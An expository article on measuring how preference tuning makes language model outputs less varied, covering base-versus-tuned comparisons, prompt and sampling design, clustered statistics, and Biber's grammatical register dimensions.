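# Measuring how preference tuning homogenizes the style and topics of language model outputs

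## What preference tuning is and what it means for outputs to become alike

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to make the answers people prefer more likely. It is one of the steps that turn a program for continuing text into a chat assistant. Many studies find that models' writing is less varied after these steps. Users noticed something similar early on. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, by the research group EleutherAI, mentions in its abstract the well-known complaint that ChatGPT could hardly produce more than a handful of jokes.

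### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting it to predict each token from the ones before. The result is a base model, which continues text. Its training so far has not favored helpful answers over any other kind of writing.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the difference between a base model and a tuned one with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completed it with George W. Bush, then ran on, mentioning the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law, John McCain and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on Llama 3.1, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Many web pages run on the way the base model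 did, so it had not exactly failed. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem an objective mismatch, because the model is trained to match the statistics of text while the user wants a task done. Often nobody can write the user's goal down as a training target either, as with the paper's example of a request for something funny.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this through imitation. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. The task is still prediction, but on different text. The model is scored on how closely it matches the collected answer, so an equally good answer in different words gets no credit for its quality.

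Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged which answer is better. Lambert stresses that it works on whole answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works on single tokens, and that it also shows the model what to avoid. He describes its effect as largely stylistic.

Developers commonly use such verdicts in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. The balance between score and penalty has an exact mathematical form, which affects how much variety survives. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on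 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a maths problem or coding task, and a program checks whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. The reward doesn't depend directly on anyone's preferences.

Many studies of lost variety use the Olmo 3 models because the Allen Institute for AI has published their whole training sequence, including the data and the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. The later stages use far less data. For the 7-billion-parameter version that reasons before it answers, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists about 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for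 reinforcement learning.

Developers do not always keep these stages separate or use all of them. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and written-out reasoning into a late part of the base model's training to prepare it for the stages that follow. So a current base model may well have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, and it does not represent untouched human writing. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 guide to reinforcement learning for language models, notes that work on verifiable reasoning and agents often skips preference tuning and goes straight from SFT to reinforcement learning.

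A comparison between a base model and a finished assistant (a tuned model, whichever stages it went through) measures the effects of all the stages at once, so it can't show how much of the homogenization comes from preference tuning. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found that answers to open-ended prompts were already strikingly similar after SFT, before any preference data was used.

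### Style, register and topic

Suppose a town closes a bridge. Someone texts a friend:

> don't take the old bridge tmrw, they've shut it!! found a crack or something. can you go round by the mill?

The local paper reports:

> The council closed the Old Bridge on Tuesday after engineers found a crack in its eastern arch. Drivers face a two-mile detour.

An engineer writes:

> Inspectors found a 2.1-metre longitudinal crack in the eastern arch. It is wider than the limit for safe loading, so the structure must be closed to vehicles.

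All three texts have the same topic, meaning what they are about, but they differ in register. *Register, Genre, and Style*, a standard linguistics textbook by Biber and Conrad, defines a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use, including its purpose. The message contains "you" and a question because it is addressed to a friend, while the reporter is addressing nobody in particular and leaves both out. Registers rarely have unique features. Conversation and news both contain nouns and pronouns, but conversation has more pronouns and news has more nouns. Linguists therefore identify a register by counting features across many texts. They can define registers broadly or narrowly, so academic prose is a register, and so is the methods section of a medical paper.

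Biber and Conrad use "style" for features that the situation does not call for, such as an author's liking for short sentences. Two reporters could write up the bridge quite differently and both be writing news. Research on language models uses the word more loosely, to cover tone and layout, such as headings and bulleted lists. The looser sense is hard to avoid, but it is still worth separating features that the situation calls for from those it does not. A tuned model that puts "you" into every text message is fitting the register, while a bulleted list in every text message is a matter of style in the strict sense, because text messages do not call for lists.

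### Four things that "homogenized" can mean

In the plainest sense, outputs become alike when they lose within-prompt variety, meaning that one model's answers to the same prompt differ less after preference tuning than before. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and compared models after SFT with models after RLHF. In summarization, outputs varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF. A third measure, of whether the outputs contradicted or implied one another, showed no real difference.

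Answers to different prompts can also sound alike. Kirk and colleagues tested for this by taking one output per input and measuring the variety of the pooled set. RLHF reduced variety on some measures, but only slightly. They took this as evidence for "mode collapse", the idea that a tuned model writes in the same style whatever the input. Other researchers use the term for repetition on a single prompt, so its meaning depends on the paper.

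Registers can move closer together, so that a text to a friend reads like a notice. Asked for the text message about the bridge, a tuned model might write "Please be aware of a closure at the Old Bridge tomorrow. I recommend the mill route as an alternative." This is a narrower effect than answers to different prompts sounding alike, because a model could open every answer with the same cheerful phrase and still use very different grammar for conversation and academic prose.

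The last kind is between-model similarity, where different models give similar answers to the same prompt. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, distinguish this from one model repeating itself and consider it more serious, because a user who consults several models for a range of ideas may still get similar ones. When they asked for a description of a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, used some identical phrases.

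A model can lose one of these and keep another. Suppose three models are given the prompt "Name a tree", and before tuning each answers oak, willow or pine equally often. After tuning, one always answers oak, one always willow and one always pine. Within-prompt variety has fallen to zero in all three, but between-model similarity has also fallen, because answers from two different models used to match a third of the time and now never do. Someone who uses only one of the models now gets one tree instead of three, while a public divided evenly among them gets the same mixture as before. Tuning could also do the reverse, leading three models that each usually name a different tree to spread their answers evenly over the same ten trees.

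A model can repeat its own answers and still differ from most other models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models 96 questions with one-word answers, eight times each. Most models agreed heavily, and 95% of all the trees named were oaks. But Claude Fable 5 answered gouda all eight times when asked for a cheese, where the usual answer was cheddar, and mango all eight times when asked for a fruit. GPT-5.6 Terra also answered mango all eight times, so how similar a model looks to others depends on which models are in the comparison.

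### Shift and narrowing

Two different changes can make a model seem to "write like an AI". In a shift, the average of some feature moves away from a reference, such as human writing or the base model's outputs. A narrowing means that the outputs become less varied, regardless of where the average ends up.

Suppose a base model writes a hundred stories, and the average sentence length per story ranges from 8 to 28 words. If the tuned model's stories range from 16 to 36, the range has shifted toward longer sentences without narrowing. If they range from 17 to 19, the midpoint is unchanged but nearly all the variety is gone.

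A recognizable AI style is evidence that model outputs have shifted away from what people usually write, but outputs that share a style can still vary in topic and wording. Measurements can also fail to distinguish a shift from a loss of variety. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared seven tuned models with human writers in five registers, using 67 grammatical features from the linguist Douglas Biber. In every setup, the models deviated from the baseline, which was the distance between two samples of human text. But the distance measure responds to any difference between two collections of text, in average or in spread, so a large value alone does not show that the models' writing varies less. The study also left out base models, because they tend not to follow instructions, so it does not show what tuning changed.

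A shift in the average and a loss of variety sometimes happen together. If half of a base model's answers contain a bulleted list and all of the tuned model's do, the average has moved and the answers no longer vary in whether they contain a list. This doesn't show that the ideas in the lists have become more alike.

Variety of wording and variety of meaning can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 base model with its fully trained reasoning version on prompts for short stories. The score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only wording would have concluded that tuning made the stories more diverse.

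A shared style can also make answers look more alike in meaning than they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the similarity scores behind the hivemind result. Among pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence. Part of that similarity comes from answering the same prompt, and part may come from a shared style. They propose a null comparison, an estimate of how similar the answers would be without homogenization. Under this comparison, the original finding is a good deal smaller but does not disappear, since the same-prompt pairs in the hivemind study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs.

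### What remains to settle

How much variety preference tuning removes depends on the task and the measure. Kirk and colleagues found a large drop in variety when models wrote summaries, but no meaningful difference when they followed general instructions. They suspected that their measures, which were made for short texts, did not work well on the longer answers.

One question about the loss of variety is which training stage causes it. Another is whether the model can no longer produce varied outputs at all, or only fails to do so by default, when the prompt does not ask for a particular style, topic or view.

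Whether the loss of variety matters depends on the task. If sixteen attempts at a sum used to give nine different answers and now all give the correct one, nothing useful has been lost. The loss does matter when sixteen requests for a story all produce the same one. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) therefore treats some homogenization as desirable and judges it according to the task.

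## Setting up a fair comparison between a base model and its tuned version

A comparison shows the effect of tuning only if the two models are otherwise the same and perform the same tasks. Matching the tasks is harder than finding matched models, because a base model and a tuned model do different things with the same prompt.

### Choosing the models

The tuned model should be trained from the base model it is compared with. Comparing one company's base model with another company's assistant would mix the effect of tuning with the effects of differences in size and training text. Having a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from the end of each training stage also helps, because researchers can then compare the model before and after each stage.

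*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several chains of checkpoints that anyone can download. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the chain includes the base model and the versions saved after SFT, DPO and the final reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1, has checkpoints for the same stages. The older OLMo 2 comes in four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, so researchers can check whether an effect depends on size.

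Karouzos and colleagues point out that the SFT stage of Olmo 3's Instruct model, the version that answers directly, started from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. The step from base to Instruct-SFT therefore covers two rounds of SFT on different data. Tülu 3 avoids this problem, but it is built on Llama, and Meta has not published Llama's training text, whereas Ettinger and colleagues have published Olmo 3's. Olmo 3 also includes models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, which help separate the effects of the stages.

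Besides the assistant-like text that developers add on purpose, the training data of recent base models probably includes AI-written text from the web. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, therefore value davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model. They compare it to "pre-nuclear steel", which is free of contamination because it was made before atomic testing. Their companion paper, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025), gives the model's training cutoff as June 2021. OpenAI withdrew the model in early 2025, so researchers now depend on outputs that others saved.

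How much the contamination matters depends on the question. If the Olmo 3 base model already writes a little like an assistant, comparing it with its tuned versions still shows what the later stages changed, but understates how far the finished model is from human writing. Measuring that distance requires human texts or an older model. davinci-002 could not replace Olmo 3 in the comparison between base and tuned models. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its models, so outsiders can't pair davinci-002 with a tuned model known to descend from it.

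### The same prompt is not the same task

Given the prompt "Write a text message telling a friend that the old bridge is closed," a tuned model writes the message. A base model instead continues the text, and may add "Now write an email to your manager with the same news," since the prompt might well come from a worksheet. Sixteen such continuations would differ a lot, partly because few of them would be text messages, and it would be a mistake to count that difference as variety lost in tuning.

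On a test of instructions with checkable requirements, such as a minimum length, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model met the requirements in 45% of first answers and the final Instruct model in 82%. Tuned models can also respond poorly to prompts that suit base models. When Milička and colleagues gave tuned models only the opening of a text, the models tended to summarize it, analyse it or answer questions in it instead of continuing it.

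A researcher often can't keep both the prompt wording and the task the same for both models. The best available approach is to use several kinds of prompt with different weaknesses and check whether the result holds across them.

**Continuing a human text** suits the base model best. Milička and colleagues built two large collections this way, AI Brown in English and AI Koditex in Czech. Each parallels an existing corpus, a collection of texts that linguists assembled to represent a language. For English they used BE21, a corpus of 500 British texts from many genres. BE21 predates ChatGPT, so its texts are probably all human. They gave a model the first 500 words of each text and kept the remaining 1,500 or so as the human continuation. The short prompt was also practical, because davinci-002 could handle only 2,049 tokens in total and 500 English words take up about 670.

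For Czech, they took 676 texts from Koditex, a similar corpus, using only written texts that were not translations and allowing one extract per source. Thirteen models from five companies then wrote continuations, totaling about 27 million tokens in English and 21.5 million in Czech. Only Llama 3.1 405B appears in both a base and a tuned version, and neither version produced usable Czech.

The base models received only the opening of each text. The tuned models also received an instruction to "continue the text in the same manner and style" for at least five thousand words. If anything, this explicit request to match the style should have helped the tuned models.

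The second parts of the human texts matter because people also change style within a text. In BE21, these parts were on average less conversational and more informational than the first parts, so a model that continued exactly in the style of the opening would differ from the human author. Milička and colleagues judge each model's deviation against this shift in the human texts.

Nieth and colleagues object to testing a model's grasp of register by having it continue a text. The opening already contains the register's grammatical patterns, so the model only has to continue them, and the result mostly reflects pretraining. They are right if the aim is to find out whether a model knows which language fits a situation. The objection is weaker when comparing a base model with its tuned version, because both get the same 500-word opening. If the tuned model still drifts further from the original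 style despite that help, the finding is stronger. But varied human openings will produce varied continuations from almost any competent model, so a failure to find narrowing in this test would be weak evidence about default behaviour.

Nieth and colleagues instead **described a situation** to the model. They wrote a separate prompt for each human text, using facts such as its topic or the people speaking, and the model had to infer the register. For fiction, they told the model that it was taking part in an online writing forum and asked it to write the opening of a story on a given idea. When they reworded the prompts for spoken conversation, the measured distances from human speech changed, but the ranking of the seven models stayed the same.

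Nieth and colleagues left base models out, but a researcher could include them by writing the situation as part of a document. For example, a base model can continue "Transcript of a phone call between two sisters about their mother's birthday:". The researcher could also put a few human examples on other subjects before the new situation. They still count this as inferring the register, because the model has to work out what the examples have in common and apply it to something new.

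**Open questions**, such as "What should I read this summer?", come closest to ordinary use of an assistant and let the model choose the style and content. A base model needs some frame for the question, such as a forum post followed by space for the first reply. The frame influences the answer, since people write differently on a forum than in a newspaper's advice column, so it is worth trying more than one.

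**Minimal prompts** also leave out the subject. A request for a news story on any topic does almost nothing to steer the topic, so the spread of topics in the outputs comes from the model. A base model could instead be given the top of a newspaper page.

On tasks with a right answer, such as school maths problems, a researcher can measure variety among only the correct outputs. The researcher can first show the base model a few worked examples to make the task clear.

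### The chat template

Developers usually train an assistant on conversations in a fixed format called a chat template. The software automatically adds special tokens, hidden from users, that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's begins. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) cites research suggesting that much of what chat training adds to a model is concentrated in the tokens between the user's text and the answer. If so, leaving out the template may remove some of the tuning's effect.

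In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself reduces variety. They gave five tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters the same requests twice, once in each model's full template and once as bare text. On six tasks that involved answering questions, using given words in a sentence and completing stories, each model wrote 10 responses to each of 512 prompts. The researchers converted the responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and calculated the average distance between responses to the same prompt. On three more tasks, they asked for 1,024 news stories, travel recommendations or book recommendations and measured how evenly the results spread across topics, places or titles.

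Bare prompts gave more variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On short everyday stories, Llama 3 8B scored 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it, and Mistral 7B scored 0.21 and 0.47. On longer creative prompts, Llama's gain was smaller, from 0.33 to 0.42. The paper calls its topic scores normalized, which should keep them between 0 and 1, but some are above 4, so they are presumably unnormalized entropies. They can still show which condition had more spread across topics.

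The special tokens explain only part of the loss of variety. Variety recovered only modestly when Yun and colleagues replaced them with meaningless markers or, in a separate test, with the plain words "user" and "assistant". Anything that looked like a conversation seemed to bring back much of the assistant's behaviour.

A bare prompt is also a format the tuned model did not see in tuning, so some of the extra variety may come from the mismatch. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on instructions in the usual template, and another on the same data with no template. On short everyday stories, the first copy scored 0.36 with its template and 0.47 without it. The second copy, also tested without a template, scored 0.40, so most of the gain disappeared once the training and testing formats matched. On longer creative prompts, the first copy scored 0.42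 with its template and 0.55 without it, and the second scored 0.53, so most of the gain remained.

Bare prompts also lower the quality of answers. The copy trained with the template solved 39% of a set of school maths problems with the template and 24% without it. Some of the variety seen without a template may therefore come from worse answers.

None of the diversity tables includes a base model, so the study can't show how much of the gap between base and tuned models comes from the template. To find out, a researcher can run the base model on bare text and the tuned model both with its template and on bare text. The run with the template reflects what users see, and the bare-text run is closer to the base model's conditions. The difference between the two tuned results roughly estimates the template's effect.

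### Sampling settings

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two settings change the draw. Temperature (T) makes the probabilities more or less even by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. If a model asked to name a tree gives oak 60%, willow 30% and pine 10% at T = 1, then at T = 0.5 oak rises to 78%, willow falls to 20% and pine falls to 2%. At T = 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which here is oak.

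Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. With top-p at 0.9, oak and willow together reach the threshold, so pine can never appear.

Both settings change within-prompt variety without changing the model. In the example, two answers match 46% of the time at T = 1 and 65% of the time at T = 0.5. A study that ran the base model at T = 1 and the tuned model at T = 0.5 could report a loss of variety that came entirely from the settings.

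Using the same settings for both models is the obvious choice, but it isn't perfectly neutral. A base model usually spreads its probability over more options, so a top-p cutoff may remove more from it than from a tuned model. Developers may also recommend different settings for different checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the recommended settings for the Olmo 3 base model were T = 1 and top-p 0.7. They found that, compared with the recommended settings, theirs lowered the base model's variety of meaning by 11% and its variety of wording by 18%. Both drops were much smaller than the ones they found after tuning.

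Nieth and colleagues set both temperature and top-p to 1, which samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. This seems the best main setting for studying what training did to those probabilities, but base models can wander at T = 1. In AI Brown, models at this temperature tended to drift away from the topic or style of the opening, while at T = 0 davinci-002 tended to repeat the same sentence. Drift raises the score on most measures of variety, so somebody should read a sample of the texts. A second run at a lower temperature would show whether the result depends on the temperature. Yun and colleagues found that raising the temperature increased variety less when the template was present, so the gap between two models can change with this setting.

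Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make results less noisy, as some researchers do, because this changes the behaviour under study and can make the average less certain.

### Length and formatting

Tuned and base models often write answers of very different lengths. In AI Brown at T = 1, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B wrote about 900 words per text and the tuned version about 1,650. This gap is unsurprising because only the tuned version had been told to write at length. Longer texts repeat more words and give steadier counts of grammatical features, so differences in length can look like differences in style or variety.

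Nieth and colleagues controlled for length by cutting all texts, human and generated, at 400 tokens or the end of the next sentence. Their grammatical counts become stable at about that length. Because they cut the human texts too, they compared openings with openings. For short answers, a researcher can ask the model for a set length or use a measure that corrects for length.

Karouzos and colleagues concluded that length does not explain their results, because tasks with answers of similar length differed greatly in how varied those answers were. Answers to maths problems and to questions about common misconceptions both averaged about 140 words, but the misconception answers were twice as varied in meaning. This compares tasks, averaged over all the models, so it doesn't rule out an effect of length when a base model and a tuned model answer the same prompt.

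Tuned models in the AI Brown corpus often began with a line such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation", and identical openings make texts look more alike than their contents are. Milička and colleagues removed these lines and any refusals from a cleaned version of the corpus, but kept the raw version for people who want to study them. Refusals were rare except when GPT-3.5 was given ChatGPT's original long system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), when they reached 7%. Because refusals tend to resemble one another, deleting them can hide some homogenization, so the results should report how many there were. Headings and bullet points should also be removed before comparing meaning, but kept when comparing style.

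### A specimen design

A manageable study could compare four models from the Tülu 3 pipeline, namely the Llama 3.1 8B base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. With five types of prompt, 50 prompts of each type and 16 samples per prompt, this gives 4 × 5 × 50 × 16 = 16,000 texts. If each text is limited to 400 tokens, the total is at most 6.4 million tokens, which takes little compute to generate with models of this size.

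| Prompt type | Base model receives | Tuned models receive | Best suited to showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | The first 500 words of a human text | The same words and a request to continue | Whether a model can keep to a given style |
| Situation | The heading of a document that implies the situation | A description of the situation and a request | Whether the language fits the register |
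| Open question | The question inside a forum post | The question | Default style and opinions |
| Minimal | The top of a page of the right kind | A request with no subject | Default range of topics |
| Right answer | Worked examples and a new problem | The same examples and problem | Variety among correct answers |

All four checkpoints generate text at temperature 1 and top-p 1, with the same length limit. The three tuned models use their chat template. Running them again on prompts without the template would add 12,000 texts and show how much the template affects their outputs.

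The 50 prompts of each type should come from different sources. Ten openings from one novel provide closer to one prompt's worth of evidence than ten, which is why Milička and colleagues took one extract per work. Minimal prompts are the hardest to find 50 of, because there are few ways to ask for text without specifying its content. A researcher can vary the kind of text requested, such as a poem, a recipe or a complaint.

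### Why the prompts are the independent units

Each checkpoint writes 800 texts for each type of prompt, but these are not 800 independent pieces of evidence, because groups of texts share the same prompt. Sixteen stories about a lighthouse keeper show a great deal about how a model handles that subject but very little about how it handles others. If that prompt is unusual, all sixteen stories will be too.

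*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives a standard formula for the size of the problem. The design effect is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per prompt and ρ measures, usually from 0 to 1, how strongly answers to the same prompt resemble each other. If ρ is 0.5 for sentence length, then with 16 answers per prompt the design effect is 8.5, and 800 texts give about as much information as 94 independent ones. A confidence interval that ignored this resemblance would be almost three times too narrow. Miller found errors of about this size in real tests. On one reading test, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

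Extra samples help only up to a point. In Miller's analysis, the variance of an average score is

(B + W/K) / N

where N is the number of prompts, K the number of samples per prompt, B the variance between prompts and W the average variance among answers to one prompt. More samples shrink W/K but leave B alone. Miller works through right-or-wrong questions whose difficulty is spread evenly, so that B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Applied to 50 prompts with 16 samples each, the formula gives a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. Raising the samples to 1,000 only lowers it to 4.1. Spending the same 800 texts on 100 prompts with 8 samples each lowers it to 3.2.

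For accuracy alone, adding prompts would help more than adding answers per prompt. But measuring variety requires comparing answers to the same prompt. Sixteen answers give 120 pairs per prompt, while eight give only 28 and can show at most eight kinds of story. Sixteen answers per prompt is a reasonable compromise between accuracy and measuring variety.

The researcher should first reduce the sixteen answers to each prompt to one variety score, then analyze the 50 scores. Because every checkpoint gets the same prompts, or close equivalents, the researcher can subtract the tuned model's score from the base model's on each prompt and average the differences. Miller recommends this pairing because some prompts lead to more varied answers from any model, and the subtraction removes much of that variation between prompts. If the average drop is 0.15 and the differences have a standard deviation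 of 0.14, the standard error is 0.14/√50, or about 0.02, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.11 to 0.19.

Another method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 50 prompts from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, draws whole clusters so that all the answers to a prompt stay together. Drawing individual answers would be especially misleading when measuring variety, because the same answer could be drawn twice and count as a perfect match with itself.

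Fifty prompts per type is still a small sample. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for this kind of correction, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas are unreliable below a few hundred data points. The specimen design could detect a large fall in variety on open questions, but it would provide only weak evidence that the fall was slightly larger there than on minimal prompts.

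The intervals also apply only to Tülu 3. They show how much the result might change with other prompts, but not with another developer's data or training methods. For a claim about preference tuning in general, each model lineage counts as one independent observation, so this design provides only one.

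## Measuring register with grammatical features

Researchers can compare matching texts from a base model and its tuned versions by measuring how far their registers differ. Linguists usually do this with multidimensional analysis, which Douglas Biber developed in a 1988 study of spoken and written English. The method gives each text several scores, including one for how conversational its grammar is, without anyone having to judge how the text sounds.

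### From counts to dimension scores

A program first labels the words in each text by grammatical category, then counts 67 features. Most are grammatical, such as past-tense verbs or questions beginning with "who" or "what", but they also include average word length and variety of vocabulary. Most counts have to be converted to rates, such as the number per 1,000 words, so that texts of different lengths can be compared. These rates are erratic for short texts. The 21-word text message about the closed bridge contains two contractions, or 95 per 1,000 words, and a third would raise the rate to 143.

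The next step puts all the features on the same scale, so that nouns don't outweigh the other features just because they are so common. The researcher takes a text's count for a feature, subtracts the average count in a reference collection and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the texts vary. If texts in the collection average 14 contractions per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 18, a phone call with 50 scores +2.

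Biber then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of features whose frequencies vary together across texts. Each group is a factor, and a feature's loading shows how strongly it belongs to the group. The University of Bamberg's *2.3 Dimensions of English* lists Biber's loadings. On the first factor, contractions load at 0.90, second-person pronouns at 0.86 and nouns at −0.80. A text with many contractions therefore also tends to have many uses of "you" and, because the loading for nouns is negative, few nouns. Biber disregarded loadings weaker than 0.30, according to the University of Bamberg's *2.1 Summary* of the method.

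The statistics show which features go together but not why. Biber explained the groupings by asking what the features do for speakers and writers. People in conversation have a listener to involve and no time to revise, so they use "you", questions and shortened forms. Writers who can revise pack information into nouns and adjectives. Biber therefore named the first factor "involved versus informational production". Linguists call a factor interpreted this way a dimension.

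To score a text on a dimension, the researcher adds the standardized counts of features with positive loadings and subtracts the counts of features with negative loadings, as the University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* explains. If the phone call's noun count is two standard deviations below average, subtracting −2 raises its score by 2. Dimension 1 has 23 features with positive loadings and five with negative loadings, so a score of +35 means that the text averages 1.25 standard deviations toward the conversational end across the 28 features.

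The other dimensions use far fewer features. Ten points is a moderate distance on Dimension 1, but on Dimension 2 it is about the full range of the averages for Biber's registers, which run from about −3 to +7.

| Dimension | Positive pole | Negative pole | Some of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | "You", contractions and verbs such as "think" raise the score; nouns and long words lower it |
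| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, "he" and "she" raise it |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Reference that depends on the situation | Relative clauses with "who" or "which" raise it; adverbs of time and place lower it |
| 4 | Overt persuasion | Little overt persuasion | "Must", "will" and "if" clauses raise it |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives and words such as "however" raise it |
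| 6 | Information elaborated while speaking | Information integrated in advance | "That" clauses and words such as "this" raise it |

The 1988 analysis also produced a seventh factor, but it contains so few features that researchers usually leave it out.

Most studies of language models reuse Biber's dimensions instead of running a new factor analysis. This makes their results easier to compare but could miss a combination of features that human registers do not have. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a new analysis of 200 student essays and encyclopedia entries, half by people and half by ChatGPT-3.5. One of its three dimensions separated ChatGPT's texts from the human ones in both registers. ChatGPT used many abstract nouns and phrases joined by "and", but few adverbs or passives. Earlier work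 on human registers had not regularly found this pattern.

### Telling a shift from a narrowing

Suppose a researcher scores human and model texts in three registers on Dimension 1. The human averages below are close to those on Biber's chart, and the model averages are invented.

| Register | Human texts | Tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | +35 | +5 | −30 |
| Fiction | 0 | −10 | −10 |
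| News | −15 | −20 | −5 |
| Distance from highest to lowest | 50 | 25 | |

The model's scores are 15 points lower on average, a shift toward informational writing. The distance between conversation and news has also halved. The registers are still in the right order, but the model's conversations are only a little more conversational than human fiction.

The average difference alone would not show the narrowing. A model that scored +20, −15 and −30 would also be 15 points lower on average, yet its registers would be as far apart as the human ones. With more registers, a researcher could plot the model's averages against the human averages and fit a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean the model kept the registers as far apart as humans do, and a slope of 0 would mean it wrote everything in the same register. In the table, the slope is about 0.49.

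Texts within a register can also become more alike. If human conversations score anywhere from +15 to +55 and the model's all score +5, the model has lost variety within conversation as well as contrast between conversation and news. Variety within a register needs a separate measure, such as the standard deviation of its scores.

Measuring the effect of tuning requires running the same test on the base model. If the base model's registers were already only 30 points apart, tuning would account for 5 of the 25 lost points.

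### Which features change

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon (2024) compared base and tuned models directly in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in February 2025. They started with 12,000 human texts, including academic papers, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave a model the first passage, asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second passage. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and counted 66 features from Biber's list.

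The tuned models used present participial clauses, as in "Leaning on the rail, she watched the river", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalizations (nouns made from other words, such as "closure" from "close") about 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did. GPT-4o used agentless passives, such as "the bridge was closed", at roughly half the human rate. For all three features, the Llama base models were closer to human writing than the tuned models were.

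Academic prose uses many passives, so the drop in passives suggests that the other two results don't simply reflect a shift toward academic writing. The tuned models seem to have picked up a dense style that matches no single human register very well.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama models showed much the same differences from human rates as the 8-billion-parameter ones, although the larger models do better on other tests.

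Even the base models' grammar differed from that of human writers. Reinhart and colleagues trained programs called classifiers to tell human texts from one model's texts using the feature counts. A simple classifier that weighed each feature separately was right about 75% of the time for the Llama base models and well over 90% for the tuned ones. One that could also use combinations of features was typically right 93% to 98% of the time. The base models apparently used individual features at fairly human rates but combined them in less human ways.

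Reinhart and colleagues kept only the 8,290 of 12,000 texts for which all six models gave a usable answer. They dropped some texts because a model had refused to continue them. If those were mostly violent or obscene, the remaining texts may understate how far the tuned models depart from human writing. A second collection, from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, offered some protection against flukes in the first. Classifiers trained on either collection also worked on the other.

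The rates are good evidence that the style shifted, but they do not establish that it narrowed. If a model doubled its nominalizations in every register, the ratios between registers would stay the same. The comparison also covers all stages of tuning together, so it does not isolate the effect of preference tuning.

Models newer than those in that study still write in the dense style. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared nine frontier and near-frontier models with human writers. All nine more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that suit living things, and most used more nouns, at least in conversation. Clark and colleagues suspect that training for maths, code and reasoning rewards packing in information. As a first test, they fine-tuned a model with a penalty for length, and its language moved away from human usage. If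 they are right, some of the noun-heavy style in recent models comes from training that has little to do with people's preferences.

### How far models drift from a given style

Milička and colleagues used all six dimensions to test how well models kept to the style of a 500-word opening. For each dimension d they subtracted the model's score from that of the human continuation, averaged the differences over all the texts and divided by a standard error:

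b_d = average(human score − model score) / SE_d

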